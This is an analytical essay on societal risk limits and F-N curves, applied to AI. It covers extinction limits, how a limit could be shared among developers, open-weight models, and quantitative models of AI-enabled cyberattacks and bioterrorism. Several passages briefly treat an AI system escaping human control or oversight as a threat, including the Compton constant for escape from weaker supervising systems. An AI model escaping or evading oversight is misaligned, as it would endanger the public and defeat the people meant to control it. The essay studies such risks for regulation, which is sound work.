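Y has more than three times the expected deaths of X. Squaring the deaths widens the gap, because Y can also cause accidents that kill up to 1,000 people. Both formulas that favour preventing large accidents therefore rank Y as worse, even though Y passes and X fails.

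This happens because the test depends only on where a curve is highest relative to the line. X exceeds the line at 100 deaths and causes no other accidents. Y comes close to the line at every size, so its accidents add up, but the test doesn't include their total.

A steeper line has the same problem. An activity fails the Dutch limit if its only possible accident kills 100 people and happens twice as often as the line allows. Another activity passes if its curve stays at 90 percent of the line from 10 to 1,000 deaths, although its weighted harm with α = 2 is about 4.5 times as high. So even a regulator who is certain that deaths should be squared can't rely on a line with slope −2 to apply that weighting.

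Jongejan also demonstrates the mismatch with a numerical example. A regulator considers a plant just acceptable and draws the limit exactly along its curve. Each year, the plant has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident with 10 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one with 100 deaths. If the regulator weights each accident by the square of its deaths, the two contribute equally to the total weighted harm. If the operator then eliminates the larger accident, the regulator should tolerate the smaller one up to twice as often, at 0.02 a year, because the total would be the same as before. But the limit for accidents with 10 or more deaths is still 0.0101 a year. That limit would be right only if an accident with 100 deaths were no worse than one with 10, and supporters of a steep line believe the opposite.

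The second problem, inconsistency, arises when a regulator judges activities together. Evans and Høj give an example of two systems judged against the limit line 1/N. One kills 10 people once in 10 years and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years, so each is exactly at the limit. Together they should be at a limit twice as high, but their combined curve reaches only 55 percent of it because the two systems meet the original line at different numbers of deaths.

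If both accidents were 50 percent more frequent, each system would fail on its own, but the two together would reach 83 percent of the doubled limit and pass. A company could therefore pass by reporting the two systems as one, without making anyone safer. Jongejan reports a related result from Evans and Verlander that shifting activities between two airlines can change whether their risk is acceptable.

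The Dutch limit line for transport applies to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre is exactly at the limit, so the route passes. On the second, one kilometre exceeds the limit fivefold and the others have very little risk, so the route fails. If those other kilometres add almost nothing, the second route has about a fifth of the first's total risk. A national government would therefore prefer the second route, even though it fails the limit.

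### What a limit line is still good for

Defenders of limit lines can reply that a line screens activities for closer examination and that nobody should use it to rank them. This answers part of the objection. An accident with 100 deaths is twice as frequent in X as the limit allows, so X deserves attention even if Y deserves more. But the reply fails if officials stop examining activities that pass, and the Dutch inspectorate found that many officials had done so.

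In Britain, the ALARP test is meant to handle activities below the line. According to Risktec, a consultancy, an operator near the bottom of the middle region may refuse a safety measure if it costs more than the improvement is worth. Y is close to the upper limit, so its operator would face a stricter test and could refuse a measure only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

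The test would also require more of Y than of X. HSE's 2008 guidance values each prevented death at £1.65 million. Before any allowance for gross disproportion, eliminating the risk for 40 years would therefore be worth about £4.4 million for Y and £1.3 million for X, so a regulator using this calculation would put Y first.

But it would do so on the basis of expected deaths, so even if this reply is right, the weighing depends on something other than the line. The reply is also less convincing where HSE doesn't enforce improvements for purely societal risk. And if a regulator did enforce the line, X would have to halve its accident's frequency or close, while Y could continue once its operator had taken every reasonably practicable measure.

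Evans and Verlander recommend replacing the line with a rule to choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, which they describe as the average harm from accidents. The weighted sum is one version of this. It avoids the inconsistency because the total for two independent systems is the sum of their totals, however a company divides its sites. A regulator could still set a limit on the total instead of at each number of deaths.

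However, somebody must then choose α, and the experiments give little reason to choose a value above 1. A high α also makes the result depend heavily on the size of the largest possible accident, which is often what analysts know least about. For the earlier hypothetical hazard, whose curve falls with slope −1 from 10 deaths up to a ceiling of 8 billion, lowering the ceiling to 80 million reduces expected deaths by only about a fifth, but it reduces the weighted harm with α = 2 by a factor of 100.

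Jongejan accepts that a formal link between limit lines and expected utility may be impossible, but still considers the lines practical tools for roughly balancing safety against cost. They help catch activities with an unusually high frequency at some number of deaths. To compare two activities, a regulator should add up the harm over the whole curve, starting with α = 1 and then checking whether a higher value changes the order. The order of X and Y never changes, because Y is more than three times as harmful as X for every α from zero upward.

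## Applying the limits to a worldwide hazard

British and Dutch authorities wrote their limits for local hazards. A burst tank can kill perhaps a few thousand people downwind, but an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes human control could kill people everywhere. Anyone judging such a hazard by a limit line has to extend the line far beyond the accidents the authorities had in mind. They also have to decide whether the line applies to one AI model, one company or the whole industry.

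### Extending the lines

To apply either formula to a worldwide hazard, we only need to use a larger N. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has offered Chernobyl and COVID as reference points. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports Russell's death tolls as about 4,000 and 20 million, respectively.

| Deaths, N or more | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
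|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Chernobyl) | 1 in 400,000 a year | 1 in 16 billion a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 |
| 20 million (COVID) | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 4 × 10^17 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6.4 × 10^22 |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so the last Dutch figure allows one extinction in a period more than four trillion times as long. This is close to meaningless as a frequency, because no record or experiment could distinguish 1 in 800 billion from 1 in 10^22. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* adds that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high in an argument that rules out a global catastrophe.

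The British figure does make sense as a limit on expected deaths. It allows an activity that could only ever kill all 8 billion people the same 0.01 expected deaths a year as a site whose only possible accident kills 50. Someone who counts every death equally can accept that limit however many people an accident could kill. Extending the British line to 8 billion deaths also doesn't loosen the limit much. A curve that followed the line from one death to 8 billion would give 0.23 expected deaths a year, about three times as many as a curve that stopped at 1,000.

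The Dutch figure is harder to defend. Squaring the deaths means that killing everyone at once is 8 billion times as bad as killing the same number of people one at a time in separate accidents. The reasons for a steep line were that large accidents shock a country and overwhelm its emergency services, and neither justifies a factor that large. The two lines differ by a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths and by 80 billion at 8 billion deaths, so the limit for the largest death tolls depends almost entirely on the choice of slope.

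Individual risk limits can be applied to a worldwide hazard without extrapolation. If an event kills everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying from it equals its yearly frequency. Dutch municipalities apply a limit of 1 in a million per year for a person at one address, even when only a single house is affected. This limit therefore rules out any activity with a yearly chance of ending humanity above 1 in a million. An activity exactly at the limit would still cause 8,000 expected deaths a year, so hardly anyone would call the limit sufficient.

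### Limits for extinction

Physicists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on the probability, one from the survival of the Moon and the other from the observed rate of supernovae. The supernova group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year run, which the group described as safe.

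Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. But someone who relies only on an upper bound should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

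Kent then derived a limit from British policy on nuclear waste disposal, which he took to forbid a risk of more than 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse if every death counts the same, so he concluded that the chance of a global catastrophe should be far below 1 in 10^15 a year. In effect he drew a line with slope −1 through a different anchor point. His line, 0.000005/N, is 2,000 times lower than the British line for chemical sites. The anchor is open to question, because the waste policy protects each member of the small group most at risk, and Kent turned this into a limit on five deaths at once. However, his argument doesn't depend on aversion to large accidents, only on the assumption that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one.

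Some people at Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which a man-made risk passes if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that humanity would survive, the extinction risk is around 1 in a billion a year. Kent objects that natural dangers don't normally excuse avoidable ones. Few people would accept an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes.

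Hong Kong uses the same frequency for sites that store dangerous goods. The Hong Kong Planning Department's F-N graph has a vertical line at 1,000 deaths that extends down to a frequency of 1 in a billion years. Hung and Lee (2020) explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that the 1,000-death cut-off keeps hazardous sites away from crowded districts, and that officials consider anything rarer than 1 in a billion years "effectively non-credible". Ignoring such rare events works for a chlorine store, because the number of people nearby limits the death toll. It would exclude too much for a worldwide hazard, since an event with a 1 in 2 billion chance per year of killing everyone would be ignored even though it adds four expected deaths a year, 400 times what the British line allows.

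The same officials describe a court case over an aviation fuel depot in Hong Kong. The depot's risk assessment had identified the sudden loss of a whole tank, but its analysts considered this so unlikely that they didn't quantify it. The owner of a nearby steel mill went to court, and Hong Kong's highest court quashed the depot's permit in 2006. An AI developer that left extinction off its curve because it seemed too unlikely would be making a similar omission, since nobody could compare the risk with a limit of 1 in 800 billion without an estimate of its probability.

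Russell derives his ceiling for AI from nuclear power. He argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if a meltdown may happen once in 10 million years, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform (2025) gives the looser figure, 1 in 100 million, as a yearly limit. Russell's ceiling is thus 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. But extinction would kill 8 billion people, 2 million times his figure for Chernobyl, so a limit proportional to deaths would be 1 in 20 trillion a year. Many meltdowns would kill fewer people than Chernobyl, which would make the proportional limit stricter still. Russell's ceiling is also lenient compared with either national line.

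A more famous number comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. According to a 1959 interview that Kent cites, Compton would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, had been above 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, defines a "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control despite the weaker systems that supervise it. The paper gives Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher than in Kent's account. The constant is an estimate of risk, not a limit, and it covers escapes rather than deaths. Putting it on an F-N graph would require an estimate of how many people an escaped system would kill.

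Here are the limits with the expected deaths they would allow if the only possible event killed 8 billion people:

| Basis | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, looser end | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell, stricter end; asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| British line | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Kent, people alive now | 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 |
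| Dutch line | 1 in 6.4 × 10^22 | about 10^−13 |

Some AI researchers think the risk is far above all of these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates that put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes much more. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 in 95 a year. That is a million times Russell's looser ceiling and 8 billion times the British line. It is even a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 a year that HSE allows for one member of the public.

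Such numbers are personal judgments and don't establish that the risk is that high. But an extinction risk of 1 in 95 a year fails every limit in this section, so people who believe these numbers don't need to choose a slope or anchor point. The choice between the limits only matters to someone who thinks the yearly chance of extinction is below about 1 in a million.

### Reasons for a stricter or a looser limit

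The usual argument for a stricter limit on extinction is that extinction would also prevent all future lives. Kent roughly estimated that 10^17 people would still be to come if about 10 billion were alive at any time, each lived 100 years, and humanity lasted for the Earth's remaining billion years. That is ten million times the number alive, so he tightened his limit by the same factor, to far below 1 in 10^22 a year.

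British policy on nuclear waste supports this somewhat, because it requires at least as much protection for future people as for present ones. But that rule is about people who will exist and might get ill. It doesn't settle whether anyone loses something by never being born, and Kent admits that it is unclear who would bear the loss. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. People who answer no have little reason to tighten the limit for the sake of future lives. Even for people who answer yes, applying the British line to 10^17 deaths gives a limit of 1 in 10^19, which is still 6,400 times looser than the Dutch limit for 8 billion deaths.

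Another argument is that nobody could learn from underestimating a worldwide hazard. Limits for chemical plants work partly because people can correct them. If analysts underestimate how often tanks burst, accidents will eventually show it, and governments can tighten the rules, as the Dutch did after the explosion in Enschede. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online survey of safety limits in other fields, argues that AI developers don't get second chances and should tolerate much less risk than the builders of a skyscraper. This is a good reason for a safety margin below whatever limit a regulator chooses, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

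The main argument for a looser limit is that AI may also save lives. Fan and colleagues estimate that influenza pandemics kill 720,000 people a year on average. A model that reduced that number by 1 percent, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, would save an average of 7,200 lives a year. An extinction risk of 9 in 10 million a year would kill the same number on average. That risk is 720,000 times what the British line allows, so a regulator who applied only this limit would reject a model that might save as many people as it kills.

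Kent partly accepts this. He agrees that a small chance of a very valuable discovery could justify some risk of catastrophe, and that his own limits might then be too strict. But he points out that benefits can make a risk worth taking but can't make it negligible, so a developer who relies on benefits should state both the risk and the benefit. A benefit also counts only if it can't be obtained without the risk. If a narrower model could speed up vaccine development without helping anyone build a weapon, the 7,200 lives would not count in favour of the dangerous model.

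The same holds for dangers that AI might avert. Compton was willing to accept a risk of 3 in a million during a world war, for a weapon he thought the Allies needed. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that AI developers are not in a similar position, because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could stop. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are such a threat will disagree and want to compare the risk of extinction with and without the model. If the model lowers the total risk, a limit on the risk it causes could do more harm than good.

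Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which seems sensible here. For disasters up to the size of COVID, people only need to agree that deaths count equally to justify a line with slope −1. A regulator would do better to set a separate limit for extinction, because the right limit depends on how much weight to give to people who don't exist yet.

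### What counts as one activity

HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", meaning one for which analysts assess the risk as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An AI model is more like the pipeline than the chemical site. It runs in many data centres at once and has users all over the world, so it has no single site boundary.

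A limit per model gives every version its own allowance if each version counts as a new activity. A company may offer one model in three sizes and update each of them every month. A limit per model can still look natural because developers test and document their models one at a time.

Russell prefers to attach conditions to the release of a system. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this to the safety requirements a manufacturer must meet before selling an aeroplane. Release is a good time to decide because a regulator can still refuse. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a limit on releases alone would not cover anything that goes wrong in that time.

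The developer is the unit closest to HSE's definition, since one company controls all its models, and using this unit also covers internal use. But even with a limit per developer, the public can't tell how much risk it faces. Suppose a regulator applies the British line to each developer, and ten developers are each at half the limit for events that kill a million people. Each passes, with a frequency of 1 in 200 million a year. Their combined frequency is 1 in 20 million a year, which is five times the limit.

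Splitting a company would lower each part's calculated risk, as at the Shell plant in Rotterdam. A developer at five times the limit would pass if it divided its models among ten subsidiaries, each at half the limit. A regulator can prevent this by treating companies under common ownership as one, but that doesn't limit the combined risk from ten independent developers.

HSE has the same problem with chemical sites, at least in theory. If each of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard installations were at its limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen about every three and a half years. This is more tolerable for local hazards, because a chemical plant in Scotland can't hurt a family in Essex. But any of the ten AI developers could kill that family, so its risk is the sum of the risks from all ten. A limit on the industry's total risk therefore matters more for a worldwide hazard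 than for chemical plants.

### Adding the curves without counting events twice

To get the industry's curve, somebody has to add the developers' frequencies at each number of deaths:

F_total(N) = F_1(N) + F_2(N) + … + F_10(N)

Expected numbers of events, unlike probabilities, can be added even when the accidents aren't independent, for example if a bad year for one developer tends to be a bad year for the others. But the sum is too high if two developers count the same event.

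Suppose a terrorist uses one company's model to design a pathogen and another's to plan its release. Both companies should include this attack in their curves, because either could have prevented it. If each reports a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year for attacks that kill a million people, and half of these attacks involve both models, the sum is 2 in 100 million. The correct total is 1.5 in 100 million:

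F_total = F_A + F_B − F_both

The sum can also be too low. Suppose either model alone would give the terrorist enough help. If the first company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the second, and vice versa. Each company could then truthfully report that its model adds nothing to the danger, and the reported total would be zero, even though the attack would not happen if both companies withdrew their models.

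Adding companies' curves also underestimates the risk when two failures count as one event. If two companies' models have the same flaw, they might fail in the same week and kill 600,000 people each. An analyst would probably call that one disaster with 1.2 million deaths. But neither company's curve extends beyond 600,000 deaths, so adding them gives a frequency of zero for disasters that kill a million or more people.

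To fix any of this, developers would have to give a regulator their lists of scenarios. Adding up their finished curves wouldn't work, because a curve doesn't show which scenarios went into it. With the lists, the regulator could count each event once, with its full death toll, and separately record which companies could have prevented it.

### Years, lifetimes and models nobody can recall

A limit also needs a time period. Most limits for industrial sites are per year, but *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists several other choices. American engineers design a bridge for a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over its life, or about 1 in 320,000 a year if it stands for 75 years. For airliners, a catastrophic failure must be rarer than 1 in a billion per flight hour. For rockets, the limit on risk to the public is 1 in 10,000 per launch.

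A limit per flight hour or per launch lets the yearly risk grow with activity. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year could have one catastrophic failure of a given kind per century and still comply. The Compton constant has the same property, because it describes a single instance of supervising an AI system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that the probability of keeping control falls exponentially over time, so analysts need to know how often the risk arises. If the constant were 3 in a million and there were 1,000 such instances a year, the chance of losing control would be 0.3 percent a year and 26 percent over a century.

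The yearly risk allowed by a limit per model lifetime depends on how often developers replace their models. If each model may have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a million deaths before it retires, a developer that replaces its model every six months is allowed twice as much risk per year as one that does so annually. A yearly limit avoids this problem but doesn't restrict how long the activity may continue. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the supernova group put an upper bound of 1 in 500 million per year on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that yearly rate, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be 63 percent.

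People also compare figures that cover different periods. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He was comparing estimates of 10 to 70 percent, with no period attached, to the nuclear limit of 1 in 10 million a year. Dividing the estimates by the limit gives a factor of 1 to 7 million. If the estimates cover the next ten years, the lower ones imply a yearly risk about a tenth as large, which reduces the factor further. Two months earlier, Russell had put the factor at 100,000 to a million. The risk would be far too high on any of these calculations, but a regulator couldn't use figures that vary this much to tell whether a developer is at half the limit or five times it.

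Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in *TI pioneer*, that because nobody can stop such models from spreading, the only remedy is a permanent safety lock in the chips. A yearly figure describes the risk from these models poorly, because the developer makes one decision and the risk continues for as long as people keep copies.

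Suppose that in its first year a model has a 1 in 100 million chance of helping someone kill a million people. The total depends on what happens next:

| Model | Total chance over 30 years |
|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, withdrawn after two years | 2 in 100 million |
| Open weights, yearly chance stays the same | 30 in 100 million |
| Open weights, yearly chance halves every year | 2 in 100 million |
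| Open weights, yearly chance doubles annually for five years, then falls to zero | 31 in 100 million |

If newer models and better defences quickly make the old model harmless, releasing its weights adds no more risk than running it on the developer's servers for two years. If people keep finding new ways to misuse it, releasing the weights adds about 15 times as much. A report on the first year would show the same risk for all four models. A regulator should therefore apply the limit for open weights to the total risk over a long stated period, before the developer publishes them. A yearly limit is good enough for a model on the developer's own servers, as long as the developer could and would shut it down when the estimate rises.

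### Sharing out a total limit

If the limit applies to the whole industry, somebody has to divide it among the developers. Equal shares are the simplest method. With a total limit of 1 in 100 million a year for events that kill a million people, each of ten developers would get 1 in a billion. But an eleventh developer would reduce everyone else's share, and a company could get a second share by splitting in two. A small firm with a few thousand users would also get as much as the largest developer.

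Dividing the risk limit among companies in proportion to their size, measured by users or computing power, removes the incentive for a company to split to get a larger total share. It also gives the largest allowances to the companies that presumably provide the most benefit. But a company can then get a larger allowance just by growing, and a very capable model with few users may be more dangerous than a weak one with many.

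Hong Kong has a different approach for projects that need an environmental permit. Hung and Lee explain that the assessment must include the risks from existing, committed and planned projects nearby, so a new project can use only the part of the limit that the others have left. This protects the overall limit, but it favours whoever came first, even if a later developer would provide the same service more safely. Letting developers trade their shares of the limit could help, because a company that can reduce its risk cheaply would sell to one that can't. But a market would also give every company a reason to understate its own risk to have more to sell, and these events are so rare that nobody would discover the understatement from the accident record.

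A fixed fraction is probably the most practical way to divide the total among developers. A regulator could allow each developer, including its subsidiaries, a twentieth of the total, however many developers there are. Up to twenty developers could then use their full shares without exceeding the total, and a new competitor would not change any company's limit. The drawback is that some of the allowance would go unused while there are only a few developers. The regulator would also have to check the combined scenarios from time to time, because some events could involve several companies.

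Any of these methods requires agreement between countries. If ten governments each allow their own developers the whole British line, the total permitted risk is ten times the limit, just as it would be if ten companies each got the whole line. Before dividing the limit, the regulator would also have to subtract from it the risk from open-weight models already in circulation, since no company can reduce that risk by withdrawing them. If those models alone exceeded the limit, there would be nothing left to divide, and governments would have to either refuse every new model or admit that the limit no longer holds.

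## Building a curve for an AI model

There is no record of AI disasters with thousands of deaths, so nobody can draw an AI model's F-N curve by counting accidents. A developer has to calculate it, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did for reactors that had never had a serious release. The calculation goes like this:

1. List the scenarios in which the AI model could contribute to many deaths.
2. Break each scenario into the steps that an attacker, or the AI system itself, would have to complete.
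3. Estimate how many attempts there are per year and how likely each step is to succeed.
4. Estimate how much the death toll would vary between successful attacks.
5. Simulate many years, drawing attempts, successes and death tolls at random.
6. For each N, count the events with N or more deaths and divide by the number of simulated years.

If the scenarios don't affect each other, two formulas give the same result as the simulation:

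successful attacks per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

F(N) = the sum, over all scenarios, of successful attacks per year × the share of them that kill N or more

Each p is the chance of completing a step for attackers who have completed all the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the probabilities this way because their product is then exactly the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Multiplying average success rates for all attackers can give a badly wrong result. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a tenth of the attackers are experts with a 90 percent chance of completing each step, while the rest have a 10 percent chance. The average success rate for a single step is 18 percent, and 18 percent cubed is 0.6 percent. But 7.4 percent of the attacks succeed, nearly all of them by experts. The estimate is too low because most of the non-experts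 fail at the first step, which raises the average success rate at the later ones.

For its simulation, *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate and each has a random size. In the simplest version, the sizes follow an exponential distribution, so only one event in 22,000 is ten or more times the average size. This distribution would fit epidemics poorly, because a few plagues account for most of the recorded deaths.

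Analysts also have to separate variation in outcomes from uncertainty about the inputs. One epidemic may kill 40,000 people and another 19 million, and the analyst may also be unsure whether such epidemics happen once in a thousand years or once in a million. Simulating with fixed inputs gives a single curve, which shows the variation. To show the uncertainty, the analyst repeats the simulation many times with new inputs each time, which gives the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

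### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has carried out much of this procedure for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals missile designs. Two concern sabotage of power grids, one small and one large.

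The team favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and left out any that seemed unrealistic or where they expected AI to make little difference. They acknowledge that the nine scenarios therefore don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

**The baseline.** For each scenario, the team first estimated the yearly damage in a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. One of the nine is ransomware: criminals break into a small or medium-sized company, copy its files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The team started from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who carry out such attacks. It then narrowed these down to skilled teams of about ten people who attack companies of this size in this particular way, which left ten teams. The other inputs were 200 attacks per team each year, a success rate of 6.4 percent, and damage of about $0.8 million per successful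 attack:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The attack's success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Breaking in has a 60 percent chance of success, running malicious code 50 percent, and gaining administrator rights 70 percent. Six further steps each have a 65 to 90 percent chance of success.

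Some of these inputs are rough. The team had three estimates for the number of attacks (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. As a check, the team calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which it found plausible.

**From test scores to probabilities.** The team then estimated how much an AI model with a given test score would help attackers. It used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to break in, how many attacking teams there would be, and how much damage each attack would do.

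Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and answered again. With ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 such estimates for a single scenario.

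Repeating this for the other eight would have taken too long, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, because there are no data linking benchmark scores to real attacks.

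A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, links the benchmark scores to the steps of the attack, and those steps to the total damage. The team turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions and sampled from them 100,000 times. Each sample used only one expert's answers, so a pessimistic expert's estimates for different steps stayed together.

With the simulated experts, the ransomware scenario came out as follows:

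| AI model that attackers can use | Yearly damage, 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million comes from multiplying central estimates, so it can't be compared directly with the most likely values in the table. When the team compared averages, AI as of October 2025 raised the damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The team attributes the decreases partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that current AI would hinder a skilled attacker and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

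These results can't be turned into an F-N curve because the harm is in dollars rather than deaths. The team chose dollars so that it could use the same unit for every scenario. This makes sense for ransomware, where most of the harm is financial. The power-grid scenarios would be a better place to start counting deaths, because about a million customers lose power in the larger one.

A more basic obstacle is that the ranges in the table describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage. The $1.7 billion in the last column means there is a 5 percent chance that the average is higher, not that losses will exceed $1.7 billion in one year out of 20. The baseline implies 128 successful ransomware attacks a year, which gives the starting height of an exceedance curve. To draw the rest, the team would need to know how much the damage varies from one attack to the next, but the experts estimated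 average damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare and very costly attacks separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know how likely the harm is to exceed a certain amount.

### Righetti's estimate for epidemics

Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to an F-N curve in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* because he counts deaths. He asks what a developer's biology tests imply about the chance of an attack. He considers only one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, build a virus that causes an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

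His evidence includes past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He identifies three barriers that AI might lower: finding a suitable virus, learning the laboratory skills to build it, and planning the operation without getting caught. His main estimate assumes that AI lowers the last two.

The link to testing is explicit. An AI system crosses the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial finds that it enables an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to build a virus as complex as influenza. It crosses the planning threshold if a panel of experts judges the attack plans it helps to write "satisfactory". Righetti then changes the inputs to his model:

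| | Biologists with a PhD and lab experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could build a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

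The 10-percentage-point increase from the trial is added directly to the graduates' share in the table, raising it from 1 to 11 percent. The model has three other inputs, which AI does not change. Between a third and two-thirds of people would be caught or stopped, depending on the group. A fifth of attacks would develop into an epidemic, and an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

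Multiplying the central values in the table shows where the extra risk comes from. Without AI, PhD biologists account for about half of the attempts by people with the necessary skills. With AI, they account for about a tenth, and science and engineering graduates account for most of the rest. There are so many graduates that even if only a tiny share want to kill people, they add substantially to the risk once they have the skills.

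Here are Righetti's results, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| | Without AI | With AI, no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

He estimates that the second figure for deaths could rise to 50,000 if AI also helped attackers find a virus. Six biosecurity experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and estimated a somewhat smaller increase, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year.

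The figure of 14,000 appears to be a median, meaning that expected deaths are as likely to be above it as below it. The average over Righetti's whole range must be higher, because the range leaves a 5 percent chance that expected deaths exceed 305,000 a year, and that chance alone contributes more than 15,000 to the average. A developer reporting a single expected-deaths figure would have to say whether it was the median or the average.

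A rough F-N curve can be drawn from these numbers. The chance of an epidemic is the value of F at 10,000 deaths, because that is where Righetti's definition starts. If his range from 100,000 to 10 million describes how much epidemics differ from each other, 95 percent of them kill at least 100,000 people and 5 percent kill at least 10 million:

| Deaths, N or more | F without AI | F with AI |
|---|---|---|
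| 10,000 | 1 in 670 a year | 1 in 95 a year |
| 100,000 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

But the range may partly describe uncertainty about the average death toll, in which case the tolls of individual epidemics would vary more than the range does, and the curve would fall more slowly at high death tolls. The curve also leaves out smaller attacks, attacks using anthrax and other agents that don't spread from person to person, and attacks by organised groups or states. Righetti considers his figure closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems.

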